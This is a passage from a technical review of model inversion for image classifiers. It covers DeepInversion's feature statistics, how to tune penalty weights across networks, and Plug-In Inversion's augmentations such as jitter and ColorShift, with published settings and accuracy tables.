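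Their remedy is to sort the real images of each class by difficulty and divide them into groups. They pass each group through the teacher with its weights frozen, so that only the running averages change, and use the new averages as the target for one batch of synthetic images. On CIFAR-10 with ten synthetic images per class, the new targets raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 student from 48.2% to 50.7%. Also starting the optimisation from real images in the same group raised it to 54.5%. The remedy requires the whole labelled training set. Without the remedy, the penalty itself favours typical images, so a "representative" goose obtained by inverting a classifier may look typical partly because of the penalty.

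The feature term may also influence colour. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their images have similar colours and backgrounds, often plain green for grass or blue for ocean. They suggest that a trained classifier keeps the details it needs, such as those of a bear's head, and simplifies the rest. They also suggest that the images look similar because they all started from the same kind of noise. They noticed that the style changed with the optimisation settings, so the network cannot be the only cause. Green areas are weaker evidence about the network here than in Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions, because the feature term favours some colours over others. Early layers respond to colour, so their stored means partly reflect the average colours of ImageNet photographs, and every batch has to match those means.

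The term affects more than colour and texture. In *Beyond Statistical Priors*, He, Chu and colleagues (2026) matched the statistics of one block of layers at a time and trained students on the resulting images. Matching a shallow block helped little more than matching none, while matching only the deepest block worked nearly as well as matching them all. The researchers also computed the statistics of individual images and found that the values for different classes overlapped in shallow blocks but formed a distinct cluster for each class in deep blocks. They conjecture that the method works because the deep statistics contain information about the meaning of images.

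The clusters are weaker evidence for this than the student accuracies, because the stored values average over all the clusters and do not describe any one class. A more cautious interpretation is that matching the deep layers gives the batch a realistic mixture of high-level features. The term can still affect object parts and scenery, so a recognisable object in a DeepInversion image is weaker evidence about the classifier than one in an image made with pixel penalties alone.

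### Inverting networks without stored statistics

Vision transformers, MLP-based networks and some CNNs, including ConvNeXt, have no stored averages to match. *Sparse Model Inversion* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2024) dropped the feature term when inverting transformers and kept the class loss and total variation. *Patch Rebirth* (Heo and Choi, 2025) uses the same two terms.

The backgrounds of such images tend to stay noisy. Hu and colleagues found that optimising the patches they identified as background reduced the class loss only from 10.78 to 10.69, whereas optimising the foreground patches reduced it to 0.12. The class loss therefore does little to guide the optimisation of the background. In a CNN with batch normalisation, the feature term would affect the background directly, because the means and variances are computed over every position in every image.

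Longer optimisation changes this. In one experiment, Heo and Choi optimised only the top part of an image. After 2,000 steps that part contained nothing recognisable, but after 4,000 steps it clearly showed features of a bee. A region that looks like background may therefore be one where the object has not formed yet.

DeepInversion's pictures include scenery, such as water around a catamaran and forest below a volcano. Hu and colleagues generated images from transformers without the feature term, and some of their birds came with mountains and lakes. Total variation contains no information about lakes, so the classifier must have supplied them, probably because it had learned to associate such scenes with birds. At least some of the scenery in DeepInversion's images may also come from the classifier's learned associations.

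### Substitutes and the data they require

The most direct substitute for stored statistics is to pass some real images through the network and compute the statistics from them. Yin and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a VGG-11 that had batch normalisation, so that they could compare the results with those from the stored statistics.

| Source of the statistics | Student accuracy, DeepInversion | Student accuracy, adaptive variant |
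|---|---|---|
| 1 real image | 61.78% | 84.28% |
| 10 real images | 80.94% | 89.99% |
| 100 real images | 83.64% | 90.52% |
| 1,000 real images | 84.53% | 90.62% |
| Stored batch normalisation values | 84.44% | 90.68% |

Statistics computed from a hundred images worked almost as well as the stored values, so the method is practical for anyone with a small sample of the training data. ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes and may well need a larger sample. The peculiarities of a small sample also affect the synthetic images. With only one real image, every synthetic batch has to match that image's statistics.

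Luo, Rui and colleagues (2025), in *InvCoSS*, compute statistics for vision transformers from the complete training set. At the end of training, all the images pass through the finished network once more. For each transformer block, the program calculates the mean and variance of every feature at every patch position. It processes the images in batches and merges the results. If the N images so far have mean μ and variance σ², and a new batch of n images has mean m and variance s², the combined values are

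mean = (Nμ + nm) / (N + n)

variance = (Nσ² + ns²) / (N + n) + Nn(μ − m)² / (N + n)²

The last term accounts for the distance between the two means. The result weights all the images equally, whereas batch normalisation's running average gives more weight to recent batches.

These statistics are also much more detailed than those of batch normalisation, which pools all the positions in an image. In ViT-B, a common transformer with 768 features per patch, a 224-pixel image with 16-pixel patches gives 196 × 768 = 150,528 means for each block, as many as there are colour values in the image. The statistics can therefore record a typical layout, such as the position of the lungs in a chest X-ray, and the penalty then imposes that layout on the synthetic images.

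Luo and colleagues designed the method for hospitals that are allowed to share a network but not their patients' scans. The hospital with the data computes the statistics, and afterwards only the network and the statistics need to be stored. Another network can then train on synthetic scans alongside new kinds of real ones, so that it does not forget the old kinds. The average of the accuracy and overlap scores on nine medical tasks was 89.17, compared with 89.03 for a method that keeps 5% of the real data. The synthetic scans showed plausible anatomy but lacked fine texture. Someone who has downloaded a published transformer without its training data cannot use the method.

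*Efficient Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Models via Statistical Flow Matching* (Xia, Du and colleagues, 2026) also uses statistics of the real data, in a method for networks trained on unlabelled images. The method loads these statistics only once, whereas the leading earlier method loaded thousands of real images at every step. The new method achieves similar or better results with a tenth of the memory and in a quarter of the time, but someone with access to the real data still has to compute the statistics.

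Other substitutes need no training images. Heo and Choi mention PSAQ-ViT, which uses the similarity between patches, and MimiQ, which aligns attention maps. Both help compress transformers by storing their numbers at lower precision.

He and colleagues replace the statistics with text and an assumption about composition. A language model writes varied descriptions of each class, and a text encoder converts them into vectors. These vectors steer a generator, a network that produces the synthetic images. Another term controls where the object appears. For each class c, the program calculates how much each position contributes to the class score and averages the resulting maps over the batch. It then compares the average map M_c with π, a bell-shaped bump near the centre of the image:

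L_SSA = average over c of [1 − cos(M_c, π)]

The cosine compares only the shapes of the two maps, so the size of the scores does not matter. The bump reflects the fact that objects in photographs tend to be near the middle. Across CNNs and transformers, students trained this way were more accurate than those trained with NAYER, the strongest earlier method. The average gain was 17.23 percentage points when teacher and student had the same type of architecture and 24.49 points when they had different types.

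The generator starts untrained, so it cannot learn from the descriptions what feathers look like. The descriptions mainly influence how similar the images of different classes are and how much the images of one class vary. The bump affects the picture more directly, because it moves the evidence for the class towards the centre even if the classifier would respond equally well to an object in the corner.

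## Setting the penalty weights for a particular network

Every penalty described so far has a weight, and a value that gives a clear picture with one network can give static or a grey blur with another. The weight sets how much the penalty counts relative to the main objective. Both change in size from one network to the next, so the weight has to change as well.

### Why a weight fails on another network

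For a loss L, a penalty R and a weight λ, the optimiser has reached a solution when the two gradients cancel:

∇L(x) + λ∇R(x) = 0

At the solution, ∇L + λ∇R = 0, so any small change to the image that lowers the loss L raises the weighted smoothness penalty λR by the same amount. If a second network has a loss ten times as large for every image, its gradient is also ten times as large, and the sum at the old solution becomes 10∇L + λ∇R, which equals 9∇L. The optimiser then keeps lowering the loss by making the image less smooth, and the noise returns. With a weight of 10λ, the condition becomes 10(∇L + λ∇R) = 0, and the solution is the same image as before.

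Real networks differ by more than a constant factor, but the ranges of their outputs also vary widely. In 2016, Mahendran and Vedaldi maximised single activations in three CNNs and, because of this variation, could not find one scaling constant that suited every architecture. Instead, they divided each activation by the largest value it reached on ImageNet's validation images, and by the squared width of the image region that affects it. This makes the penalty weights easier to reuse, but it requires real images.

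With the cross-entropy loss, the balance also depends on the network's confidence. The length of this loss's gradient is 1 − p_y times the length of the gradient of the target logit's lead over the other logits, where p_y is the probability of the target class. If λ∇R has length 0.01 and the gradient of the lead has length 1, the loss and the penalty balance at a probability of 0.99. If the lead is ten times as steep, they balance at 0.999. Steeper logits mostly raise the confidence at which the two balance, and the tenfold rule is exact only when the loss itself is ten times as large.

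The size of the penalties also depends on the network. DeepInversion's feature term is a sum over all batch normalisation layers. ResNet-50 has 53 of these layers, and VGG-11-BN (VGG-11 with batch normalisation) has 8. If every layer had the same mismatch, the sum would be 6.6 times larger for ResNet-50.

Image size affects total variation. A 224 by 224 image has 49 times as many pixels as a 32 by 32 image. If neighbouring pixels differ by the same amounts in both images, the sum of squared differences grows about 49-fold, and its square root about 7-fold. But if the large image is a smooth enlargement of the small one, neighbouring pixels differ by only a seventh as much, and the sum of squares hardly changes. The right correction for image size therefore depends on whether the extra pixels contain new detail.

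The appropriate penalty weights also depend on the units of the pixel values. Yin and colleagues used standardised values between about −2.1 and 2.6, whereas many earlier programs used values between about −128 and 128. Differences between neighbouring pixels are about 57 times larger on the second scale, and their squares are more than 3,000 times larger.

### Published settings

The table lists weights from four papers. DeiT is a family of vision transformers.

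| Source | Network | Total variation weight | Feature weight | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahendran and Vedaldi, first study | AlexNet, layers 1–6 | 0.5 | none | Error and appearance |
| Same | AlexNet, layers 7–12 | 5 | none | Error and appearance |
| Same | AlexNet, layers 13–20 | 50 | none | Error and appearance |
| Yin and colleagues | VGG-11 and ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1, 5, 10 and 100 | Student accuracy |
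| Same | ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, ImageNet | 10⁻⁴ | 0.01 | No search reported |
| Same, for adding new classes | ResNet-18, ImageNet | 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 0.1 | 0.1 | Similar magnitudes, then appearance |
| Same, for adding new classes | VGG-16-BN, ImageNet | 6 × 10⁻⁵ and 0.2 | 0.03 | Similar magnitudes, then appearance |
| Hu and colleagues | DeiT-Tiny and DeiT-Base | 10⁻⁴ | none | Taken from Yin and colleagues |
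| Heo and Choi | DeiT-Tiny, -Small and -Base | 10⁻⁴ | none | Taken from Yin and colleagues |

The total variation weights cannot be compared between papers because the formulas and units differ. Where the table gives two values, the first is for a penalty on squared differences and the second is for a penalty on absolute differences.

DeepInversion's feature weights are easier to compare because they all multiply the same formula. The CIFAR-10 values are 100 to 10,000 times the main ImageNet value, and differences in the number of layers explain a factor of seven at most. In the experiments on adding new classes, ResNet-18 should need a smaller weight than VGG-16-BN because it has more batch normalisation layers (20 against 13), but Yin and colleagues gave it a weight more than three times as large.

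Yin and colleagues also used two feature weights, 0.01 and 0.1, for the same ImageNet ResNet-18. With the larger weight, they made half as many updates, used a higher learning rate and added the penalty on absolute differences. Someone who copies a published weight should therefore also copy the number of updates, the learning rate and the other penalties.

### One network, a hundredfold range

One weight may not be enough even for a single network. Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed 100 validation photographs from each of 20 layers of AlexNet, using three total variation weights. They measured error as the distance between the activations of the reconstruction and the original, divided by the average distance between the activations of two different photographs. An error of 100% means that the reconstruction's activations are as far from the original's as an unrelated photograph's are on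 average.

| Layer | λ = 0.5 | λ = 5 | λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 10.0% | 20.2% | 40.8% |
| Fourth convolution | 14.9% | 13.3% | 23.3% |
| Class scores | 5.3% | 5.9% | 8.5% |

For the first convolution, raising the weight a hundredfold quadruples the error. This layer's activations determine the photograph almost pixel by pixel, so smoothing the image changes them directly. The class scores determine far less of the image, and many smooth images match them almost as well as a noisy one does.

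The fourth convolution has its lowest error at the middle value of λ. If the optimiser always found the exact minimum of the objective, a larger λ could never reduce the error. The dip suggests that a moderate penalty also makes the search easier.

Mahendran and Vedaldi chose a penalty weight of 0.5 for the first convolution, 5 for the fourth and 50 for the class scores. They would have chosen 0.5 for the class scores if they had gone by reconstruction error alone. They acknowledged that one could tune the weight that way, but preferred to judge the pictures because the method is meant to produce visually meaningful images.

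### A starting value

Mahendran and Vedaldi also gave a rule for a first guess, which is to make every term of the objective about 1 for a reasonable image. They began with the loss:

‖Φ(σx) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖²

Here Φ₀ is the list of activations to match, and σ is the average norm of a natural image, so x has a norm of about 1. The loss is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if all the activations are zero.

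Next comes the penalty. Let the image have H × W pixels, let B be the largest normal pixel value, and let neighbouring pixels typically differ by a small fraction a of B. The total variation of x is then about HW(aB)^β / σ^β, and the weight that brings it to 1 is the reciprocal:

λ ≈ σ^β / (HW (aB)^β)

The same reasoning gives σ^α / (HW B^α) for the α-norm, the penalty that keeps pixel values in range.

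With β = 2, λ is proportional to 1/a², so underestimating a by a factor of ten makes λ a hundred times too large. Mahendran and Vedaldi suggested a = 1% as an example. Their published α-norm weight of 2.16 × 10⁸ implies that σ²/(HWB²) is about 0.43 for a 227 by 227 pixel image. With a = 1%, the rule then gives a total variation weight of about 4,300, far above the 0.5 to 50 that they used. In the 2016 study, they put the typical difference between neighbouring pixels at about 12. If B is 128, a is nearly 10% and the rule gives about 47, close to their setting for the deep layers. It is therefore better to measure a on a few photographs, which need not come from the training data, than to guess it.

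The 2016 version builds this scaling into the penalties by dividing each by the image area and a typical value. The one remaining adjustable number is a constant C, which multiplies the loss and so acts like 1/λ. Mahendran and Vedaldi report that without this scaling they had to tune the settings carefully for each type of representation. Even with it, they lowered C for deeper layers. In AlexNet, C was 300 up to the third convolution, then 100, 20 and finally 1 for the deepest layers. In VGG-VD-16, a deeper CNN, it stayed at 300 up to the tenth convolution. Scaling corrects for units and ranges, but not for how much of the image a layer determines.

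Class inversion has no Φ₀, but the cross-entropy has a natural starting value, about 2.3 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand if the network initially gives every class equal probability. A more direct method is to compare the gradients, since they must balance. A practitioner can run the inversion for a few hundred steps with a weak penalty, then measure the lengths of ∇L and ∇R at the resulting image. If they are 0.02 and 40, a weight of 0.0005 makes the weighted penalty gradient as long as the loss gradient. It is better not to measure at the start, because random noise has far higher total variation than any image worth keeping.

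### Sweeping the weight

The first guess may still be wrong by a factor of ten or more, so the next step is to try a wide grid of weights, such as 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 times that guess. Smaller steps are wasteful at this stage. Mahendran and Vedaldi's three weights were a factor of ten apart, and each tenfold step roughly doubled the error for the first convolution.

If the weight is too low, the class score is very high but the picture is full of fine static or saturated dots. If it is too high, edges soften, colours fade and small parts disappear, until the target class no longer scores highest. A second sweep in steps of two or three can narrow the useful range between these extremes.

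A poorly chosen step size can produce the same effects as a penalty that is too weak or too strong. With plain gradient descent on squared differences (β = 2), each penalty step multiplies the strength of a checkerboard pattern by 1 − 16ηλ, where η is the step size. If ηλ is greater than 1/8, this factor is below −1, so the checkerboard flips and grows at every step. The result looks like the static of a weak penalty even though the penalty is too strong. Halving the step size distinguishes the two cases, because a checkerboard caused by overshooting then shrinks or disappears. Mahendran and Vedaldi set their initial step to a hundredth of the one that would cancel the range penalty in a single update.

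If a run stops too early, the image may still contain static from the starting image that the penalty has not had time to remove. This static can be mistaken for the effect of a wrong weight. Comparisons between weights are therefore fair only if each run continues until the image stops changing, or at least if all runs have the same length.

Testing a weight also takes several random starting images, or seeds. A single seed can produce an unusually clear or poor picture, and a difference between the results for two weights means little if it is smaller than the differences between seeds. In the 2016 study, Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed 24 photographs from 24 seeds each. The standard deviation of the error was about 0.02 or less for every setting except C = 1, which had the strongest regularisation. Most people need fewer seeds, but more than one, particularly with a strong penalty.

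The computing time needed to tune the weights depends on the method. Mahendran and Vedaldi needed about 300 steps per image, which took between a few seconds and a few minutes on an ordinary processor, so trying five weights with four seeds each is practical. For DeepInversion, Yin and colleagues needed two hours on eight GPUs for one batch of ImageNet images. Trying five values for each of its three weights would mean 125 combinations and, at one batch each, 2,000 GPU-hours. Smaller batches need less computation, but they make the batch statistics used by the feature term less reliable.

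With several penalties, it is tempting to tune them one at a time. The condition for a solution then becomes

∇L + λ₁∇R₁ + λ₂∇R₂ = 0

so changing λ₁ moves the image to a place where ∇R₂ is different, and the best λ₂ may no longer be the same. Yosinski and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing all their settings at random. A cheaper compromise is to tune the weights in turn and then go back to the first one.

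### What to select for

A sweep produces a set of images, and someone still has to decide which is best. The criteria in use favour different weights.

Judging images by eye directly measures whether people can interpret them, but it is slow, and two people may choose differently. Mahendran and Vedaldi's study with 13 participants compared only three strengths (C = infinity, 100 and 1), so it cannot show whether an intermediate value would have been better than the strong setting participants preferred for the deepest layers.

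Reconstruction error is objective, but it can be computed only for representation inversion. It also measures only agreement with the network, so using it to set the weights for deep layers tends to give penalties too weak to produce a readable picture. In their 2016 study, Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the strength of regularisation had little or no effect on the error for AlexNet's deeper layers, so the error was of little use for choosing weights there. They also checked how often the network gave the reconstruction the same class as the original. With suitable penalty weights, it did so more than 80% of the time in most cases, but even strange-looking reconstructions from deep layers were given the same class.

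For class inversion, the nearest equivalent to error is the network's confidence in the target class. Choosing λ to maximise confidence alone would give λ = 0 and bring back the fooling images. Error and confidence are more useful as limits. A practitioner can look for the weakest penalty that gives a readable picture and the strongest that keeps error or confidence acceptable, and show images from both ends of this range. Images made with the weaker penalty depend less on the prior.

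Yin and colleagues chose their CIFAR-10 weights by the accuracy of a student network. Measuring that accuracy requires labelled test images, which someone who has only the original network will not have. The criterion also may not single out one picture, because their four best feature weights cover a hundredfold range.

Accuracy can also be high when the images show very little. Heo and Choi trained a transformer on 32 synthetic CIFAR-10 images, keeping only 24% of the patches in each. Accuracy was 92.52% with the patches that had the highest attention in the inverted network, 92.75% with those that had the lowest, and 92.74% with a random selection. They also trained a student only on "airplane" images made with their own method. It reached 93.84% accuracy across all ten CIFAR-10 classes, close to its teacher's 95.4%. The student had already learned from ImageNet, which must have helped,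 but images can evidently be useful for training even when they don't represent their class well.

Automated search can try far more combinations of weights than a person can inspect, but its results will reflect the faults of whichever score it uses. It will find noise if it maximises confidence, or training material if it maximises student accuracy. A second classifier could score the images instead, as Baust and colleagues did to compare smoothing methods. This would reject quirks of the inverted network, but also anything real that only this network has learned. No score in these papers measures faithfulness directly, so a person still has to decide what the picture is for.

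### Choosing the picture one expects

Choosing penalty weights by eye becomes circular when the images are meant to be evidence of what the network has learned. Suppose a classifier recognises wolves partly by snow. With a weak penalty, its images show patches of fur among bright, grainy areas, while a stronger penalty removes the grain and leaves something like a wolf's head. A researcher who expects a wolf will probably keep the stronger penalty, and may then report that the network has learned the shape of a wolf's head. The head may well come from the network, but the researcher used that expectation to choose which of the network's cues to show and which to smooth away.

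The problem grows with the number of attempts. Five weights, four seeds and three step sizes give 60 pictures of the wolf class, and the most wolf-like of them is weaker evidence about the network than a picture made with settings fixed in advance.

Comparisons between networks have a similar weakness. Tuning each network separately until its images look good may hide real differences, while using one weight for all of them may create differences that come from the gradient balance and are unrelated to what the networks have learned. In the 2016 study, Mahendran and Vedaldi used C = 1 for activation maximisation in all three CNNs. VGG-VD-16 gave more saturated colours than the other two for units in its convolutional layers, but more washed-out colours for classes. They attributed both effects to the network's lack of normalisation layers. Since the effects go in opposite directions, a difference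 in the effective strength of the penalties is at least as plausible an explanation.

One partial remedy is to tune the weight on some classes and then freeze it for the classes under study, so that the expected answer cannot influence it. Mahendran and Vedaldi did something similar by using the same setting for every photograph at a given layer. They also showed the first filters of each layer rather than hand-picking units that were easy to interpret. Another partial remedy is to publish the images from the whole sweep of weights, so that readers can see whether the wolf's head appears over a hundredfold range, in which case the choice of weight matters little, or at only one setting.

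### Hand-set weights in recent work

Researchers still set these weights by hand. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, used them to interpret a ResNet-18 trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Flovik first trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-describes the classifier's activations as a combination of a few features. To see what a feature φ_l represents, the method then searches for an image that maximises

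φ_l(x) − λ_L2 ‖x‖² − λ_TV TV(x)

For one feature, the search began with noise, then produced round shapes and finally the dimpled texture of golf balls. Flovik's description gives the two penalty weights only as symbols, so readers cannot tell how strongly the penalties shaped the result. The penalties are unlikely to have produced the texture, because neither favours dimples.

With an autoencoder, the right penalty weights also depend on the scale of its features. If all its encoder weights double and its decoder weights halve, it reconstructs the activations as before, but every feature value is twice as large. Both penalty weights would then have to double to give the same picture. Training limits this rescaling by penalising large feature values, and Flovik set the strength of that penalty to 10⁻³ for the ResNet-18 and 10⁻² for a vision transformer. Penalty weights tuned for one autoencoder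 may therefore fail on another, even if both were trained on the same classifier's activations.

Work on vision transformers tends to reuse a published value. *Sparse Model Inversion*, by Hu and colleagues, speeds up inversion by discarding the 30% of remaining image patches that receive the least attention after 50, 100, 200 and 300 steps, which leaves about a quarter of the original patches. This made inversion 2.6 times faster for DeiT-Tiny and 3.8 times faster for DeiT-Base. *Patch Rebirth*, by Heo and Choi, instead sets aside the patches with the most attention at regular intervals as a finished partial image, and continues to optimise the rest. One run of 4,000 steps can yield four partial images, and the method is up to ten times faster than inverting whole images.

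Both methods use a total variation weight of 10⁻⁴ for every transformer they invert. Hu and colleagues cite DeepInversion for this value, and Heo and Choi call it standard practice. But in DeepInversion, Yin and colleagues chose it for ResNets and used it with a learning rate of 0.05, 20,000 updates and a feature term that the transformer methods lack. The transformer methods use a learning rate of 0.25 and 4,000 updates.

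The formula may have changed as well. Yin and colleagues describe total variation as a norm of the difference between the whole image and a copy shifted by one pixel, which takes one square root for the entire image. The formula printed in the two transformer papers adds up a separate norm for each pixel. If every pixel of a 224 × 224 image differs from its neighbour by the same amount d, the first formula gives about 224d and the second about 50,000d. If the programs follow the printed formulas, the same weight of 10⁻⁴ makes the penalty on this image over 200 times stronger in the transformer methods.

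The noisy backgrounds in Hu and colleagues' transformer images suggest that the balance between the class loss and the penalty should be rechecked. They attribute the noise to background patches barely affecting the class loss. But where ∇L is zero, the balance condition requires ∇R to be zero too, so the region should end up flat for any positive λ. Persistent noise means either that the run stopped before reaching balance or that a small class gradient still outweighed the penalty. Longer runs and a sweep over λ would distinguish the two explanations.

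Both groups wanted images for compressing or training other networks, and they judged the images by accuracy. An untuned weight does little harm for that purpose if the accuracy is good. Anyone who reuses the method to find out what a transformer has learned about bees or birds should tune the weight again.

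## Random augmentations in place of penalties

A penalty weight has to balance two gradients whose sizes vary from network to network. Random augmentations remove the need for this balance because they add no second term to the objective that would need a weight. At every step, the program shifts, recolours or otherwise alters the image before passing it to the network, so only an image that scores well under many such changes keeps a low loss.

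### Keeping the class under random changes

Let t be a random change to the image, drawn from a chosen distribution T. The objective becomes

x̂ = arg min over x of E[L(f(t(x)), y)], with t drawn from T

where E is the average over all the possible changes. Computing this average exactly would take far too many passes through the network. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes the usual shortcut, which is to draw a new t at every step and backpropagate through the change as well as the network.

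Ghiasi and colleagues use random augmentations because they hypothesise that different views of the same image should get similar scores for the target class. A picture of a goose still shows a goose after it is shifted three pixels to the left, but static that scores highly because of exactly how its pixels line up with the network's filters may lose that score after the same shift.

Jitter, a small random shift, is the oldest of these augmentations. *Feature Visualization* credits it to Mordvintsev and colleagues (2015) and reports that even small shifts, rotations and changes of scale are very effective, especially when combined with a penalty on high frequencies.

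Jitter works well against the checkerboard patterns that subsampling layers leave in the gradient, because these patterns stay in place when the image moves. Suppose one row of the gradient contains the pattern +1, −1, +1, −1. If the program shifts the image by one pixel, the new gradient contains the same pattern in the same place. Backpropagation then undoes the shift, which turns the pattern into −1, +1, −1, +1. Over many steps with random shifts, the two versions cancel. The part of the gradient that belongs to the goose moves with the goose, so undoing the shift puts it back where it was, and it accumulates. Coarser patterns need larger shifts. A ResNet-50 subsamples by a total factor of 32, so the shifts have to span about 32 pixels to cancel the coarsest patterns.

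*Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) derives a related result for attacks on classifiers. If small shifts barely change the gradient, averaging the gradient over all shifts of up to k pixels is equivalent to convolving a single gradient with a kernel 2k + 1 pixels wide. For k = 10, this requires one gradient computation instead of 441. Under this assumption, jitter smooths the gradient, like the filters that Baust and colleagues used. In practice, jitter is more selective than a blur because it preserves details that move with the image.

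Shifting an image leaves an empty strip along its edge. Flovik deals with this by adding a 16-pixel grey border before shifting by up to 8 pixels. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) optimise a 336-by-336-pixel image and pass a 224-pixel window of it to the network, so they need no border.

Horizontal flips are the other common augmentation. In a linear model with score w·x, averaging over flips replaces w with the average of w and its mirror image, so the resulting picture is symmetrical. A deep network can respond to geese facing either way without blending them, but flips still rule out images that score well in only one orientation, so they suit geese better than road signs with lettering.

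The settings are easier to transfer between networks because there is no penalty weight. If another network's loss is ten times as large for every image, its average over the augmentations is also ten times as large, and the same images minimise it. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so the step length hardly changes either. The augmentations have their own settings, such as the largest shift, but these are measured in pixels or brightness and do not depend on the scale of the network's outputs.

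An image can keep its class under random changes and still look like something else. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* used the same averaged objective to produce adversarial examples that keep their wrong label under a chosen set of transformations. Augmentations therefore shrink the set of solutions without removing every misleading one. They are also an image prior, which assumes that certain changes do not matter, and Flovik calls them implicit regularisers.

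### The components of Plug-In Inversion

Ghiasi and colleagues designed Plug-In Inversion to work on any differentiable classifier with the same settings. It uses no penalties and instead combines jitter with four other components called ColorShift, ensembling, zoom and centering.

ColorShift changes the brightness and contrast of each colour channel at random:

ColorShift(x) = σx − μ

The program draws each channel's μ uniformly between −α and α. It computes σ as e^u, with u drawn uniformly between −β and β, so σ is as likely to reduce the contrast as to increase it. For α = β = 1, the values used throughout, μ lies between −1 and 1 and σ between 0.37 and 2.72.

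For example, red-channel values of 0.5 and 0.7 in two neighbouring pixels become 0.7 and 1.1 when σ = 2 and μ = 0.3, and 0.65 and 0.75 when σ = 0.5 and μ = −0.4. The edge between the pixels stays in the same place and the same pixel remains brighter, but the difference between them is four times as large in the first case as in the second. Because green and blue change independently of red, the hue changes too.

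In a linear model, ColorShift would achieve nothing. The gradient of w·(σx − μ) with respect to x is w with each channel multiplied by its σ, and these factors have the same average in every channel, so the expected pattern is still w. ColorShift's effect must therefore come from the network's non-linearity. Plausibly, static that raises the score at one brightness and contrast fails to do so at another, so its contributions to the gradient cancel, while those of shapes that raise it under every setting add up. Ghiasi and colleagues similarly conjecture that unnatural colours force the optimiser to find meaningful content, because it can no longer reach a high score through realistic colours alone.

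They also tried four common augmentations in place of ColorShift: flips, random crops, random greyscale and colour jitter (moderate random changes to brightness, contrast, saturation and hue). They judged ColorShift the most effective, based on the images from two ResNet-50 networks.

Ensembling applies several different ColorShifts to the same image and averages the losses. With e copies, the random variation that ColorShift adds to the gradient falls by a factor of √e, or about 5.7 for 32 copies. Ghiasi and colleagues tested ensembles of 1 to 64 copies. Larger ensembles gave slightly better pictures, but one or two copies were satisfactory, which is useful for large transformers that leave little memory for more copies.

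Zoom starts with a small image and enlarges it at intervals, so that the overall structure forms before the fine texture. Yin and colleagues had done something similar in DeepInversion to save time, but Plug-In Inversion keeps enlarging the image until the end. In a demonstration with the class "jay", the image made without zoom showed the bird cut in two at the edges of the picture.

Centering starts with a patch in the middle of the image and later surrounds it with fresh noise. Without centering, parts of a Border terrier drifted towards the edges, because a CNN responds to them almost equally well anywhere in the image. Ghiasi and colleagues describe centering and ColorShift as new to model inversion, although an earlier method, multifaceted feature visualisation, also favoured the centre.

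### From 28 pixels to 224

For a final image R pixels wide, the algorithm starts with noise of width R/8, or 28 pixels for R = 224. It then runs seven stages. Stage s enlarges the image to a width of (2s + 1)R/16 pixels, then adds a border of noise to bring the width to (s + 1)R/8.

| Stage | Width after enlarging | Width after adding noise | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 56 | 400 |
| 2 | 70 | 84 | 400 |
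| 3 | 98 | 112 | 400 |
| 4 | 126 | 140 | 400 |
| 5 | 154 | 168 | 400 |
| 6 | 182 | 196 | 400 |
| 7 | 210 | 224 | 400 |

The border of noise is always 7 pixels wide on each side. For each update, the program shifts the image at random and makes up to 32 copies, each with its own ColorShift. It passes the copies through the network, averages their losses and uses Adam to change the original image. The learning rate starts each stage at 0.01 and falls gradually during the stage.

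Seven stages of 400 updates make 2,800 updates. With 32 copies, the network processes 89,600 images, forwards and backwards, to produce one picture. The early images are small, and a CNN's compute is roughly proportional to the number of pixels, so the total equals about 40,600 passes at full size. This is about twice as many as DeepInversion uses per image for its 20,000 updates at full resolution. A typical vision transformer takes a fixed number of patches, so a program has to enlarge or pad the smaller images first, which the pseudocode omits.

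The schedule strongly affects the layout. Everything that forms during stage 1 grows with each later enlargement and ends up in a central square about 117 pixels wide, roughly a quarter of the picture. The optimiser changes this square in all 2,800 updates, but the outermost border in only 400.

### Total variation with and without ColorShift

Ghiasi and colleagues tested whether ColorShift makes penalties unnecessary by inverting a ResNet-50 for the class "ATM" with a cross-entropy loss and a total variation penalty. They tried six penalty weights, with and without ColorShift. The pictures made without ColorShift showed the usual trade-off between noise and blur, while those made with it looked much the same at every weight. ColorShift also worked with no penalty.

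The figure labels the weights only by their logarithms, from −9 to −4, and omits the base. The largest weight would be 100,000 times the smallest in base ten, but about 150 times with natural logarithms. Natural logarithms seem more likely, because the usual weight for this network, 0.0005, would fall outside the range in base ten.

The network in this experiment was a robust classifier, whose prediction stays the same under small worst-case changes to the image. Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge that such networks are easier to invert than ordinary ones and call this one a toy example. Unlike the final method, the setup drew new ColorShift values only when the patch grew, and the other demonstrations on this network kept the total variation penalty to resemble earlier methods. The sweep is therefore weak evidence of how sensitive an ordinary network would be to the weight. The final method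 is better evidence that penalties can be dropped, because it inverts ordinary networks without any.

### One group of settings for many networks

The appendix to the Plug-In Inversion paper lists 69 pretrained networks: 24 CNNs, 32 transformers and 13 MLPs. For the class "volcano", Ghiasi and colleagues show pictures from many of these networks, all made with the same settings. The quality varies, but they found recognisable, well-placed content in every picture. The same settings also worked for vision transformers fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Ghiasi and colleagues are thought to be the first to have inverted transformers and large MLP-based networks trained on ImageNet.

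For a numerical comparison, they made one image per ImageNet class from ViT B-32, a transformer with 32-pixel patches, and from ResMLP-36, an MLP-based network. They did the same with DeepDream, which uses the two pixel penalties, and then used a range of other networks to classify the images from both methods. In the table, top-1 accuracy is how often the intended class ranked first, and top-5 accuracy is how often it ranked in the top five.

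| Inverted network | Method | Top-1 | Top-5 | Inception score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT B-32 | Plug-In Inversion | 77.0% | 89.5% | 28.17 |
| ViT B-32 | DeepDream | 35.2% | 49.6% | 2.72 |
| ResMLP-36 | Plug-In Inversion | 49.2% | 62.0% | 6.79 |
| ResMLP-36 | DeepDream | 51.3% | 61.3% | 3.27 |

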